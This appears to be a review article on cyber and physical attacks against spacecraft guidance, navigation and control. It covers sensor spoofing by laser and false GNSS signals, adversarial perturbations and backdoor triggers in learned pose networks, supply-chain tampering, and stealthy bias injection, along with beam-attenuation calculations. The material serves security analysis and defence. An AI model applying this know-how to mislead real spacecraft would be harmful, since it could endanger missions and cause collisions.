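# Attacks on Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance, Navigation and Control

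## How a spacecraft knows where it is and where it points

A spacecraft uses guidance, navigation and control (GNC) to choose a path, work out its position and orientation, and follow the path by firing thrusters or turning wheels. An attacker tries to make the craft misjudge its situation, for instance by shining light into a camera, broadcasting a false navigation signal or altering data on board. The craft then responds correctly to false information. These attacks matter more now that some spacecraft dock, hold formation and avoid debris without human involvement, and engineers have begun to hand parts of this work to neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

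### The control loop

A spacecraft's state is its position, velocity, attitude (the direction it points) and rate of rotation. GNC software estimates and controls this state in a loop. Sensors take measurements, and a state estimator combines them with a model of the craft's expected motion to produce a best estimate. Guidance compares the estimate with the goal and picks a path, control turns the remaining error into a command, and the actuators (wheels, magnetic coils or thrusters) carry it out. The sensors then measure again. The attitude loop on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German research satellite described in *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), runs once a second.

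Everything after the estimator relies only on its estimate. If the craft is pointing correctly but the estimate is 5° too far left, the controller turns the craft 5° to the right.

The controller is usually simple. A common type is the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which commands one torque to reduce the pointing error and another to oppose the rotation, so the craft turns towards its goal and slows down before it gets there. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, point out that engineers can analyse such controllers mathematically before launch, which matters when the hardware costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Learned controllers do not yet offer the same assurance. They also note that humans still plan most large movements; NASA's Deep Space 1 probe appears to have been the first to plan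 its own turns on board.

Reaction wheels do most of the turning. When a motor speeds up a flywheel in one direction, the spacecraft rotates in the other. Magnetic coils also turn the craft by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. Neither method uses propellant, but changing orbit normally means firing thrusters, which use fuel that the craft can rarely replace. A wrong turn is often reversible, but undoing a wrong burn uses more fuel on top of what the burn already used.

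### What the sensors measure

A star tracker is a camera that matches the stars it sees to a catalogue and gives the craft's full attitude. It is the most precise attitude sensor in common use, with errors on the order of an arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree), according to Samir (2025), in *Attitude Determination and Control of GPS Satellites*. A sun sensor is a much cruder light detector that gives only the direction of the Sun, so the craft's rotation about that line remains unknown. Satellites use it to orient themselves after start-up, and many point at the Sun when something goes wrong, to keep sunlight on the solar panels.

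Gyroscopes measure how fast the craft is rotating. Software adds up the rotation over time to calculate attitude, but small measurement errors also add up, causing the estimate to drift. Spacecraft therefore usually pair gyroscopes with star trackers. The gyroscopes fill the gaps between star-tracker readings, and each reading removes the drift.

Many spacecraft near the Earth find their position with a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver like the one in a phone. Each GPS satellite, about 20,200 km up, broadcasts its orbit and a precise time stamp. The receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock.

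When a spacecraft is close to another object, knowing its absolute position is no longer precise enough, and it has to measure the object directly. A camera is light and uses little power, but it records only directions, so software must infer distance from the target's known size or from a second viewpoint. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses, but it is heavier and uses more power. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) cites a rendezvous lidar that weighs 12.4 to 15.3 kg and draws about 71 watts. That lidar has roughly three times the mass of the whole InnoCube satellite, which explains much of the interest in using a single camera instead.

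### Blending the readings

No single sensor is good enough, so the estimator keeps a running best guess and corrects it whenever a measurement arrives:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

In the usual notation, the update is x̂ₙₑw = x̂ₚᵣₑd + K(z − Hx̂ₚᵣₑd), where x̂ is the estimated state, z is the measurement, H converts a state into the sensor reading expected in that state, and K is the gain. Suppose the motion model predicts that a docking craft is 100 m from its target, and the lidar reads 104 m. With a gain of 0.25, the new estimate is 101 m. As the gain rises from 0 to 1, the estimate moves from the predicted distance to the lidar reading. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator in this field, computes the gain from the stated uncertainty of the model and of the sensor.

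That uncertainty describes ordinary noise, and the equation has no term for readings chosen by an attacker. Designers often add a check that rejects any measurement too far from the prediction, but a false reading within the permitted range still shifts the estimate, and the next prediction starts from that shifted estimate.

### Docking, constellation-keeping and landing

In a rendezvous, one spacecraft (the chaser) matches its orbit to that of another object (the target) and closes in. ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026) reports laboratory trials of two camera systems designed to guide a servicing craft from hundreds of metres away to within a few centimetres. A cooperative target helps the chaser with lights around its docking port and a radio link that shares the target's measurements. A dead satellite has neither, so the chaser must use its own sensors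 to work out how the satellite is oriented and whether it is tumbling.

Such approaches are no longer unusual. The commercial Mission Extension Vehicles have used conventional methods to dock autonomously with communications satellites and extend the satellites' working lives. In September 2026, *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other* (Wall, 2026) reported that two Impulse Space craft had passed within about 200 m of each other.

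Constellation-keeping is slower. The Earth's bulge, the gravity of the Sun and Moon, and the pressure of sunlight all push satellites out of place, and small burns put them back. Samir gives a tolerance of ±2° of longitude for a GPS satellite. Craft flying in close formation must hold much tighter spacing. Constellation operators must also respond to conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between objects in orbit. The decision to move depends heavily on tracking data and warnings from outside the satellite, so a false warning could affect it even if every onboard sensor worked perfectly.

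Landing leaves the least time to recheck a navigation estimate. A lander typically combines gyroscopes and accelerometers with a radar or lidar altimeter, and may compare camera images with a stored map of the ground. Mars has no GPS-like service to check the result against. A chaser can usually stop or back away if its estimate seems unreliable, but a lander low on fuel and close to the surface has to act on whatever estimate it has.

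### Networks that judge pose from a picture

Pose is the position and orientation of one object relative to another. Estimating it from a single image is hard in orbit because there is no air to soften the light, so shadows go black and sunlit metal overexposes. The most accurate systems work in stages. One program finds the target in the image and crops around it. A neural network then marks known points on the target, such as corners and antenna tips, and a geometric solver calculates the pose that would put those points where the network marked them. In other designs, the network outputs the pose directly. *FastPose-ViT* (Ancey, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind that takes 75 milliseconds per image on a small low-power computer. It rivalled the staged methods when training and test images were alike, but fell behind them on photographs of a physical model.

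Those photographs come from SPEED+, the standard benchmark. It contains about 60,000 computer-generated images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 real images of a mock-up in a Stanford laboratory. One set of real images, "lightbox", imitates the soft glow of the Earth, and the other, "sunlamp", imitates direct sunlight. Church and Nikolian trained their model only on the generated images and reached mean rotation errors of 1.17° on lightbox and 1.56° on sunlamp. The best previous results they knew of were 1.75° and 2.66°.

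The test that produced those numbers supplied the correct crop, so the network never had to find the target. The target's shape was also known in advance. The best result took twelve network passes per image, because three models each processed four rotated views of it. On an embedded computer of a type that has flown in space, a batch of four views took half a second at 32 watts, so all twelve would take about a second and a half, not counting other processing.

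The best system also made a few errors much larger than its mean. It was wrong by more than 30° in about one lightbox image in 1,000 and one sunlamp image in 500. Tango is nearly symmetric, and the wrong answer was often its mirror image. An estimator that tracks the target over time should reject an isolated jump of this kind, but a run of them, or a wrong answer on the first image, would be harder to catch.

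Pose estimation does not strictly require knowing the target's shape in advance. Heydrich, Bonham-Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Test of Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo-based Pose Estimation*, used two cameras and a neural network with no prior model of the target. In a laboratory with robot arms, their mean errors were 0.61 cm in position and 2.34° in orientation, and each estimate took just under 1.5 seconds on flight-like hardware. However, their target was a plywood satellite, and they left debris-like shapes for future work.

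### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A spacecraft can also use machine learning to choose its actions. In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It repeats this many millions of times, nearly always in simulation. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chapin and colleagues, for example, rewarded a free-flying robot for getting closer to the desired pose and penalised it for moving fast.

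This kind of penalty discourages a behaviour without forbidding it. *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) simulated a learned docking policy under seventeen operating limits, including an approach corridor and a maximum closing speed. The policy captured the target in 78.7% of runs. A conventional controller captured it every time but broke limits on 33.1% of steps, about three times the policy's rate.

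### What has flown by late 2026

Few learned policies have run in orbit. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 application papers published up to October 2026. Three reported a learned policy running in orbit, and two of those described the same flight. Another 131 fell into a category that was mostly simplified or unspecified simulation. An earlier attempt on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite tested the software and its interfaces but never used the learned controller for closed-loop control.

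Djebko and colleagues trained an attitude controller entirely in simulation, uploaded it to the InnoCube satellite as a file of about 105 kilobytes, and on 17 December 2025 had it perform seven turns in a row. All seven settled within 1° on each axis. The satellite's ordinary PD controller did so in three of seven, but the comparison is weak because its designers had only needed pointing accurate to 17° and had not tuned it for finer pointing. Stronger evidence for the learned controller is that it coped with reaction wheels that sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up, a fault absent from its training.

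The experiment tested control but not navigation. InnoCube has no star tracker, and the team derived attitude from the gyroscopes alone, measured from an arbitrary starting direction. A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored wheel speeds and rotation rates and could switch the controller off. It never had to, but its limits concern dangerous motion, and a spacecraft turning gently towards the wrong part of the sky would not exceed them.

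The other flight was inside the International Space Station, with Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that uses electric fans to move through the cabin. On 27 May 2025 Chapin and colleagues used a learned policy in place of its standard controller, kept the normal software for estimating position, and completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The first attempt to redock failed. On-board checks found that the position error was too large and switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. The team could not establish the cause but suspected the robot's estimate of its own position, which would mean that the failure came from the navigation software and not the learned policy.

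Stanford researchers have flown a more cautious design on the same type of robot. In *Flight Validation of Learning-Based Trajectory Optimization for the Astrobee Free-Flyer* (2025), a neural network proposes only a rough initial path, and a conventional optimiser then refines it, which preserves the optimiser's mathematical guarantees. *AI helps pilot free-flying robot around the International Space Station* reports that this cuts computing time by roughly 50% to 60%.

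More ambitious systems are in development. *An Artificial CORTEX to Guide Satellite Rescue Missions* (Gough, 2026) covers a project to dock autonomously with defunct satellites, and *Stanford Engineers Teach Spacecraft to "Dream" Their Way to the Space Station* (Tomaswick, 2026) covers a preprint on docking using learned mental simulations. For now, attacks on learned spacecraft controllers mostly target simulated systems, while attacks on conventional sensors and estimators concern craft already in orbit.

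### Kinds of attack

Jamming drowns out or blinds a sensor or receiver so that it gives no useful reading. The update equation then has no correction to apply, and the estimate drifts on prediction alone, which a well-designed craft can notice. Spoofing gives the sensor or receiver false input that it accepts as real, such as a counterfeit GPS signal. The craft still applies a correction, but the attacker influences its size and direction.

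An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network produce a wrong output. It exploits the way the network responds to its input, whereas glare can cause errors only by accident. A person looking at the altered image may notice nothing wrong.

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal numerical weights, and black-box if the attacker lacks that knowledge and must instead, for example, study the model's answers or practise on a similar one. Real cases can fall in between. Church and Nikolian built their pose network on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that Meta has released. They left its original weights unchanged and trained a comparatively small set of additions, so an attacker could download most of the network without access to the finished version.

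## Who could attack, by what route, and how orbit differs from the ground

To mislead a spacecraft's GNC system, an attacker has to reach its sensors, its software or the people who command it. Most published work on such attacks is expert analysis, in which engineers and security researchers use satellite designs and known attacks on other machines to work out what an attacker could do in orbit.

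### Attackers

In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues sort possible attackers into six groups: activists and other individuals, commercial competitors, terrorist groups, insiders, organised criminals and states. A competitor might corrupt a rival's training data to delay a launch, while a criminal group might want a ransom. Most of these groups would find GNC a difficult target. Blinding a star tracker from the ground requires a laser that can follow a moving satellite, and tampering with the tracker before launch requires access to its manufacturer. States and insiders are the most likely to have that equipment or access, though more groups could attack a badly protected satellite.

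Liu and Sun (2026), in *Temporal Risk on Satellites*, rank attackers partly by how well they can time an attack. They list five skills: acting on the satellite while it is within reach, forecasting when that will be, sensing what the satellite is doing, synchronising an action with a narrow window, and hiding the effects among ordinary faults. In their ranking, the least skilled attackers have only the first skill. Because insiders know the mission's schedule and internal data, they have every skill except hiding. Large organised teams and states have all five.

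### Routes in

An attacker who takes over a satellite operator's computers can command the satellite with the operator's authority. *Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures* (Castanon Remy and Xu, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which a malicious email or a software flaw lets the attacker into the ground network (the entry point), and the harm appears in orbit (the impact point). Criminals and states could both do this, and an insider would not need to break in. Encrypting the radio link does not stop this attack, because the commands come from a legitimate source. *SpaceCOP* (Bailey and Tinney, 2026) gives examples of properly authenticated commands that could still do damage, such as a reaction-wheel torque beyond safe limits or a thruster firing outside its planned window.

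An intruder on the ground may be able to endanger a spacecraft without sending it commands. Castanon Remy and Xu note that false entries in a database of orbiting objects could give operators the wrong positions and contribute to a collision. Learned controllers are another target. The InnoCube team uploaded theirs as a single file, and anyone able to swap such a file before upload would replace the controller. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, also worry about companies that rent out time on ground antennas, because this gives remote customers access to equipment that once belonged to a single operator.

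An attacker with a transmitter can bypass the operator and send commands directly to the satellite. This requires line of sight, a suitable antenna, the right frequency and message format and, on a well-protected satellite, the cryptographic keys. Liu and Sun cite studies of firmware from satellites in orbit that found command channels with no protection and no access control. A small, skilled team could plausibly command a satellite like that, but commanding a protected one would require stolen keys or a flaw in the radio's software. An attacker needs no keys to jam signals, or to send counterfeit GNSS signals to a receiver that does not check their source.

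Satellite builders buy many GNC parts from outside suppliers. *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma* (McAmis, Willison et al., 2026) points out that star trackers and reaction wheels contain their own processors and often run proprietary software that the mission's designers cannot inspect. Someone with access to the supplier, most plausibly a state or an insider, could alter that software before launch and need no further contact with the satellite. An altered star tracker would still see the real stars, so it could base its false readings on the true ones, which a broken sensor cannot do. Some companies now build satellites in large numbers, so the same altered component could end up in a whole fleet.

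Learned systems also depend on suppliers of data and weights. Church and Nikolian, for example, built their pose network on Meta's DINOv3. Thummala and colleagues advise against putting open-source models from the internet straight onto spacecraft, because such models may contain unknown vulnerabilities. An attacker who tampered with a popular model could reach many missions, but would have little control over what each team later did with it.

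Malicious code on the flight computer can reach GNC data unless the two are isolated from each other. In NASA's core Flight System (cFS), open-source flight software used by many missions, separate applications exchange messages over a shared channel called the software bus. Without further barriers, a hostile application could interfere with sensor messages on that bus. The attacker first needs a way to run code on board, perhaps through a software update or an altered component. Some satellites also run programs for outside customers, and a malicious customer would already be authorized to run code there.

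The last route is to interfere with what a spacecraft's cameras see, which requires no computer intrusion. A camera has to let in light, and ESA's *Spacecraft Jamming* (2022) warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop a laser attack on optical sensors because it abuses a normal feature of the system. Laser attacks from the ground are mainly open to states, which have the lasers and tracking equipment. Much simpler methods could work close to the target. Thummala and colleagues imagine someone altering the markings on a rocket's landing ship so that the rocket's camera misreads them. A satellite's owner could similarly change its appearance to confuse an approaching spacecraft. Another spacecraft could shine a light into the camera from nearby, and commercial craft now fly within a few hundred metres of each other.

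Shigol and colleagues weight each part of a satellite system by how easily an attacker can reach a model that runs there: 1.0 for users' equipment, 0.7 for the ground segment, 0.4 for the payload and 0.1 for the bus, which keeps the satellite powered and correctly pointed. GNC normally runs on the bus, the hardest part to reach on this scale. Shigol and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are judgements. They reran the analysis with different weights for different orbits and found the same ranking of threats, but if an orbit's weight scales every attack on a satellite equally, changing it could not reorder them. None of the five applications they scored involves GNC. The weights also measure access to the model, so they are of little use for assessing an attacker who only needs to change what is in the camera's view.

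### How orbit differs from the ground

Technicians can usually reach a chemical plant, car or drone to repair it, but nobody can normally touch a satellite after launch. This protects the satellite at first, because an attacker cannot plug a device into its wiring. It also helps an attacker who has already got in, because operators cannot remove the altered part or take out its memory for examination. Bailey and Tinney note that even a software update can be risky.

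Industrial plants and connected cars can report trouble at any time, but a satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station for only around ten minutes at a time. Bandwidth is also limited, so operators have to choose which telemetry to receive. Bailey and Tinney warn that an attack may happen between passes, or take effect faster than an operator can respond. The attacker also has to wait for a clear line of sight, but can choose a place under the satellite's path where the operator has no station. On balance, short contacts favour the attacker, especially one whose malicious code is already on board.

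Orbits are predictable, unlike the movements of cars and drones. An attacker can calculate days ahead when a satellite will pass overhead or enter the Earth's shadow. The defender can also use this predictability to detect false data. A satellite that is not firing its thrusters follows a smooth path, so a sudden jump in its apparent position should stand out more than it would for a drone making small, irregular movements in gusty wind. Bailey and Tinney add that commands and software activity are regular enough for a monitor to learn what is normal. The Aerospace Corporation's *Spoofing* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks called SPARTA, cautions that a physical model relying on the same corrupted sensors as the rest of the craft may reproduce the attacker's false picture instead of exposing it. If the defender has an independent source of data, predictability probably helps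 them more than the attacker, at least until the craft starts a manoeuvre.

Spacecraft also have little power to spare for computing, which favours the attacker. Checking every docking image for tampering, or running a second network as a cross-check, would take processor time from navigation. Thummala and colleagues argue that a model simplified to run quickly on board may be easier to fool, and that an attacker could waste energy by forcing needless calculations. Industrial controllers are often weak computers too, but a plant can run its security monitoring on a separate machine.

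Satellites also differ from drones in how long they operate. An attack on a drone has to do its harm within a single flight, but satellites operate for years, and McAmis and colleagues point out that an attack too weak to matter during a drone flight can add up over that time. For example, a slight bias in a position estimate might make each correction use only a little extra fuel. The contrast is with other vehicles, since industrial plants also run for decades. A long mission gives the defender a long record of normal behaviour, although an error present since launch would be part of that record.

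Radiation makes attacks harder to recognise. A charged particle can flip a bit in a satellite's memory, an error called a single-event upset. According to Bailey and Tinney, abnormal sensor values can indicate either such an upset or deliberate manipulation, and a clock error can indicate either ordinary drift or spoofing. The Aerospace Corporation warns that an attacker may time an operation to coincide with a natural peak in radiation. An engineer who sees a strange reading in a factory has fewer innocent explanations to rule out and can inspect the sensor.

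The defender has a clear advantage in that attacks on a satellite are hard to test. A researcher can buy a car and test its vision system with thousands of altered images. Nobody outside the mission can do that with a satellite's docking camera, whose output normally goes only to the flight software. Thummala and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead find a maintenance interface that accepts queries, or practise on a similar model, since aerospace teams often train on similar data. Public resources such as SPEED+ and DINOv3 make practice easier, though a docking network may also have learned the shape of a particular target. Because queries are hard to make, there is some doubt about Shigol and colleagues' results too. The attack they found in four of their five cases is an "interactive" form of poisoning, which presumably requires the attacker to observe the model's decisions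 and adapt.

Spacecraft have fewer safe ways to respond to an attack than systems on the ground, which favours the attacker, most of all during a landing. A car can pull over and an industrial plant can usually shut down, but a satellite in low orbit keeps moving at about 7.5 km per second whatever its software does. McAmis and colleagues note that a drone can land many metres from its intended spot and still be safe. A satellite can enter safe mode, which drops non-essential work to try to preserve power and communications, but they point out that it may still rely on a compromised star tracker in this mode. The Aerospace Corporation also warns that an attacker might fake a fault to push a craft into safe mode, if security is weaker in that mode.

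A collision in orbit can scatter debris that threatens satellites whose owners have no part in the dispute. This danger should restrain states that depend on their own satellites, but would do little to restrain a group that has none. Castanon Remy and Xu's taxonomy includes using a hijacked satellite to ram another, but they know of only accidental collisions.

### A taxonomy for learned systems

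Thummala and colleagues show engineers how to work out which attacks on machine learning matter for a particular spacecraft. They first separate predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which create new data. Nearly all learned GNC is predictive. They then examine six parameters.

1. Mission objectives and operational context determine which failures matter. For a rocket landing on a ship, fooling the camera could be disastrous, while stealing the camera's training data would hardly affect the landing.
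2. Resource constraints include computing power, energy and bandwidth. They affect how simple the model has to be and how quickly operators can notice or repair damage.
3. The learning architecture, method and stage determine where an attacker would tamper with training. If engineers train the model before launch, the obvious target is their computers on the ground. If several satellites learn together in orbit, one compromised member could pass a corrupted update to the others.
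4. Storage architecture matters because different memories hold different things. A solid-state drive can hold a whole model, while EEPROM, a smaller and slower kind of memory, is more likely to hold settings. An attacker who changed a stored threshold could disable one function and leave the rest working.
5. Access to command and data handling, the subsystem that processes commands and stores data, decides whether an attacker can alter the model directly.
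6. Model exposure covers how much outsiders know about the model, whether they can query it, and whether it resembles other models on which they could practise.

The list is useful for finding weak points, but it gives no way to score them or estimate how likely an attack is. The parameters also apply at different stages, since exposure matters most before an attacker can write to the spacecraft's memory and storage matters only afterwards.

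### When subtlety is worth the trouble

Thummala and colleagues argue that an attacker with command access is unlikely to subtly alter a model's inputs, such as its images, because deleting or corrupting the model directly is faster and more powerful. The same reasoning applies beyond machine learning, since an attacker who can fire the thrusters does not need to trick the navigation software into firing them.

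This is persuasive if the attacker wants quick damage and does not mind being discovered. It also weakens one of the paper's own experiments, in which malicious software already on board added noise to landing images. An attacker with that much access would probably have simpler options.

An attacker who fears retaliation might prefer to cause a navigation error, which has many innocent explanations. A destructive command can leave a record that investigators may trace to a stolen account. A state might also want to shorten a satellite's life gradually or keep hidden access for a future conflict, and one dramatic command would reveal the intrusion. Better monitoring also favors subtle attacks, because a monitor that flags unusual thruster commands may not react when the spacecraft orders an ordinary burn based on a false position.

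These reasons favour stealth in general, but a stealthy attack does not require an adversarial perturbation. An attacker who can alter the data on board could add a small, steady bias to the sensor readings. This would work on conventional software as well as learned systems, without the need to calculate which pixels to change.

Adversarial perturbations make more sense for attackers without command access. The owner of a target satellite, for example, may control what a chaser sees but nothing inside the chaser. Similarly, an attacker who has compromised only the camera can alter only the images. A backdoor could also suit someone who had access to the training data but expects no access after launch. The model would behave normally until a chosen pattern appeared in view. Thummala and colleagues' objection does not apply in these cases because the attacker cannot issue commands directly.

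### What the public catalogues cover

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the US government, maintains the Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis catalogue, or SPARTA. It sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve) and technique (how), and pairs techniques with countermeasures. According to New Space Economy, version 3.2, released in March 2026, has nine tactics and more than 85 techniques. The corporation has since revised individual entries. Via Satellite's *DHS Promotes Latest Space Cybersecurity Research in SPARTA* (2026) reports two additions, a set of behaviours that may reveal an attack (April 2025) and a ranking of countermeasures (March 2026).

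SPARTA's *Spoofing* entry, last revised in August 2026, covers deception of conventional GNC sensors: star trackers, gyroscopes, sun sensors, magnetometers and GNSS receivers. The false input can be electrical, optical or magnetic, or it can be forged data packets. The entry distinguishes small biases, which mislead the estimator, from sudden changes, which may trigger a fault response.

Thummala and colleagues argued in 2024 that SPARTA neglected learned systems. They wrote that it mentioned poisoned training data only as a way to blind intrusion detection software, did not cover fooling onboard vision by changing a target's appearance, and did not separate training on the ground from training in orbit. The entry they cited, The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), was revised in March 2026 but still concerns security monitoring.

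A neighbouring entry, the Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), has changed more. It originally dealt with poisoning the training data of security features. The current version, which the corporation also revised in March 2026, includes "guidance aids" and training on simulated scenes. It describes how a trigger pattern in an image could later cause a misclassification at a time and place of the attacker's choosing. This answers part of the complaint, but the attack still begins with corrupted training data. None of these entries covers a pattern on a target that fools a network trained on clean data, which Thummala and colleagues considered the most important omission.

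ESA's catalogue, SPACE-SHIELD, has a similar structure. Its entry on optical jamming, revised in March 2026, covers lasers that blind or damage cameras and other optical sensors. It omits light that leaves a camera working but causes it to produce incorrect data.

Castanon Remy and Xu's broader taxonomy of December 2025 divides attacks into counterspace attacks (such as missiles and nuclear explosions), electromagnetic attacks, and cyber attacks, and gives an entry point and an impact point for each type. It has no category for machine learning, and it lists false GNSS signals only as a threat to receivers on the ground, although many satellites also navigate with GNSS. An engineer using it as a checklist could therefore miss two ways to mislead an autonomous spacecraft.

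Liu and Sun's time-based analysis, published in August 2026, addresses a different weakness: SPARTA's risk scores don't change during a mission. SPARTA scores each technique from 1 to 25, based on likelihood and impact, with separate scores for satellites of high, medium and low criticality. Liu and Sun show why the scores should change, using an attack that floods a communications satellite with traffic to drain its battery. SPARTA's scale gives this attack a 25 for a highly critical satellite. Liu and Sun score it 16 in sunlight, when the solar panels can keep up, and 24 in the Earth's shadow, when the satellite relies on its battery. The same reasoning applies to GNC, since a false position reading that a satellite has time to correct during a quiet orbit might cause a collision during docking.

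Such scores can look more exact than they are. SPARTA rates sensor spoofing at 21 and poisoned training data at 14 for a highly critical satellite, but these scores are expert judgements about motive, difficulty and harm. The Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA User Guide* describes the catalogue as an attempt to collect unclassified research. An entry is therefore good evidence that specialists consider a technique possible, but weak evidence of how often anyone will try it or how often it will work. A missing entry does not show that an attack is impossible. Liu and Sun acknowledge that public incident data are too scarce and incomplete to check their own scores.

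### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance for private satellite operators, *Introduction to Cybersecurity for Commercial Satellite Operations*, in July 2023. Thummala and colleagues found no mention in it of attacks on machine learning. NIST has a separate taxonomy of such attacks and a framework for managing AI risks, but Shigol and colleagues note that the framework is deliberately not specific to any field. An operator with a learned docking system would have to combine the satellite and AI guidance, and work out alone which tests a camera needs before it is used to steer a spacecraft.

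The European Commission proposed binding rules, the EU Space Act, in June 2025. International Bar Association's *EU Space Act* describes the proposal as the first attempt at EU-wide requirements for the safety, cybersecurity, resilience and sustainability of space operations. By mid-2026 it was not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from May, covers the talks between governments. The governments still disagreed about the law's scope, governance and treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The European Parliament had not adopted its first-reading position. Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act* reports that the EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for an agreement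 in the second half of the year.

A general duty to manage cyber risk would presumably cover navigation software, including neural networks. Whether it led to better testing of those networks would depend on the detailed standards, because an operator could protect its command link and ground network thoroughly without ever testing its docking camera with altered images. The Act might not cover collision warnings. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm that compared the negotiating texts, reports that the Council wants to exclude providers of collision-avoidance services from the Act entirely.

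## Calculations and signal tests: false light and false navigation signals

An outsider without access to a satellite's software can still send it light and radio signals. Whether these could mislead its GNC system depends first on how much energy reaches the satellite, from which direction, and how closely the signals resemble those the sensor is designed to detect. Most of the evidence comes from calculations, supported by a few bench tests and one experiment in which a real satellite recorded false navigation signals sent from the ground.

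### Blinding a sensor and steering it

For decades, engineers have studied lasers that dazzle or damage satellites. *Space System Threat Models Must Account for Satellite Sensor Spoofing*, a 2023 position paper by Cyr, Long and colleagues, considers a subtler attack that uses a laser to change a sensor's reading. Blinding a sensor, a form of jamming, requires only enough light, while steering it, a form of spoofing, requires light that shifts the reading by an amount the attacker chooses while the sensor still appears healthy.

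The argument for taking steering seriously comes from work on the ground. Researchers have used lasers and projectors to falsify what the lidar and cameras of self-driving cars detect, and sound to falsify accelerometer and gyroscope readings. Small satellites increasingly use similar off-the-shelf parts. But the ground attacks had worked only at distances under 100 m, and even satellites in low orbit are hundreds of kilometres up.

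The position paper lists seven kinds of sensor and rates how sophisticated an attack on each would probably have to be.

| Sensor | Possible attack | Expected sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| Star or horizon tracker | Imitate a star pattern or horizon to change the apparent attitude | High |
| Sun sensor or similar light detector | Shift the apparent direction of the Sun | Moderate |
| Gyroscope or other inertial sensor | Use light to create a false rotation reading | High |
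| Solar cell | Inject a signal into the power system | Low |
| Temperature sensor | Heat one area so that the craft wastes power or turns | Low |
| Propellant pressure sensor | Falsify the apparent state of the propellant | High |
| Payload camera | Add patterns that hide or alter objects | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, and the one for gyroscopes is especially speculative. On the ground, attackers can shake a gyroscope with sound, but sound does not travel through a vacuum. A laser would have to disturb the sensor by heating it or through a similar effect, and Cyr and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on this.

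Blinding a star tracker is much easier than steering a spacecraft with false stars. A tracker has to detect faint stars, so a fairly weak beam can swamp it. But it matches a pattern of several stars to its star catalogue, and a single distant laser appears as only one bright point. Cyr and colleagues suggest that an attacker might create more spots by exploiting reflections inside the lens, or the way some cameras read out an image row by row. The spots would still have to form a pattern that the software accepted. ESA's SPACE-SHIELD catalogue lists the star tracker as a protective measure, and its entry, *Star tracker* (2022), calls the attitude estimate "extremely difficult to spoof". That is plausible for false starlight, but it would not hold if an attacker had altered the tracker's software.

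### How light weakens with distance

To estimate how much light could reach a satellite, Cyr and colleagues use the standard formula for a laser beam:

I(r, z) = [2P₀ / (πw₀²)] / [1 + (z/L)²] × exp(−2r² / (w₀²[1 + (z/L)²])), where L = πw₀² / (M²λ)

Here, I is the intensity (power per unit area) at a distance z from the laser and r from the centre of the beam. P₀ is the laser's total power, w₀ is the beam's radius where it is narrowest, and λ is the wavelength. M² describes beam quality and equals 1 for a perfect beam. The Rayleigh length L is roughly how far the beam travels before it spreads noticeably.

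In the far field, where z is much greater than L, the intensity at the centre of the beam falls with the square of the distance. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, is 72 times as far away as one passing overhead at 500 km, so the same beam would be about 5,000 (72²) times weaker there. This is the main reason low satellites are more exposed to lasers on the ground.

The 5,000-fold figure does not apply to very wide beams. A perfect beam with a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a radius of 10 cm has a Rayleigh length of about 31 km, so 500 km is well into the far field. At a radius of 50 cm, the Rayleigh length is about 785 km. That beam has barely spread at 500 km, and it is only about 1,500 times weaker at 36,000 km than at 500 km.

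Air takes away much of this advantage. In *Characterizing Laser Signal Injection* (2023), a doctoral thesis that develops the position paper, Cyr gives a formula for the average effect of turbulence on a wide beam fired from the ground:

average intensity = intensity in a vacuum / [1 + (2√2 w₀/r₀)^(5/3)]

Fried's parameter, r₀, is larger when the air is calmer. If r₀ is 10 cm, a beam with a radius of 10 cm keeps about 15% of its vacuum intensity, while one with a radius of 50 cm keeps just over 1%. In the far field, the wider beam would be 25 times as intense in a vacuum, but through this air it is only about twice as intense. Adaptive optics, which use mirrors that change shape to cancel the distortion, can recover some of the loss, and their use would suggest that the attacker is a state.

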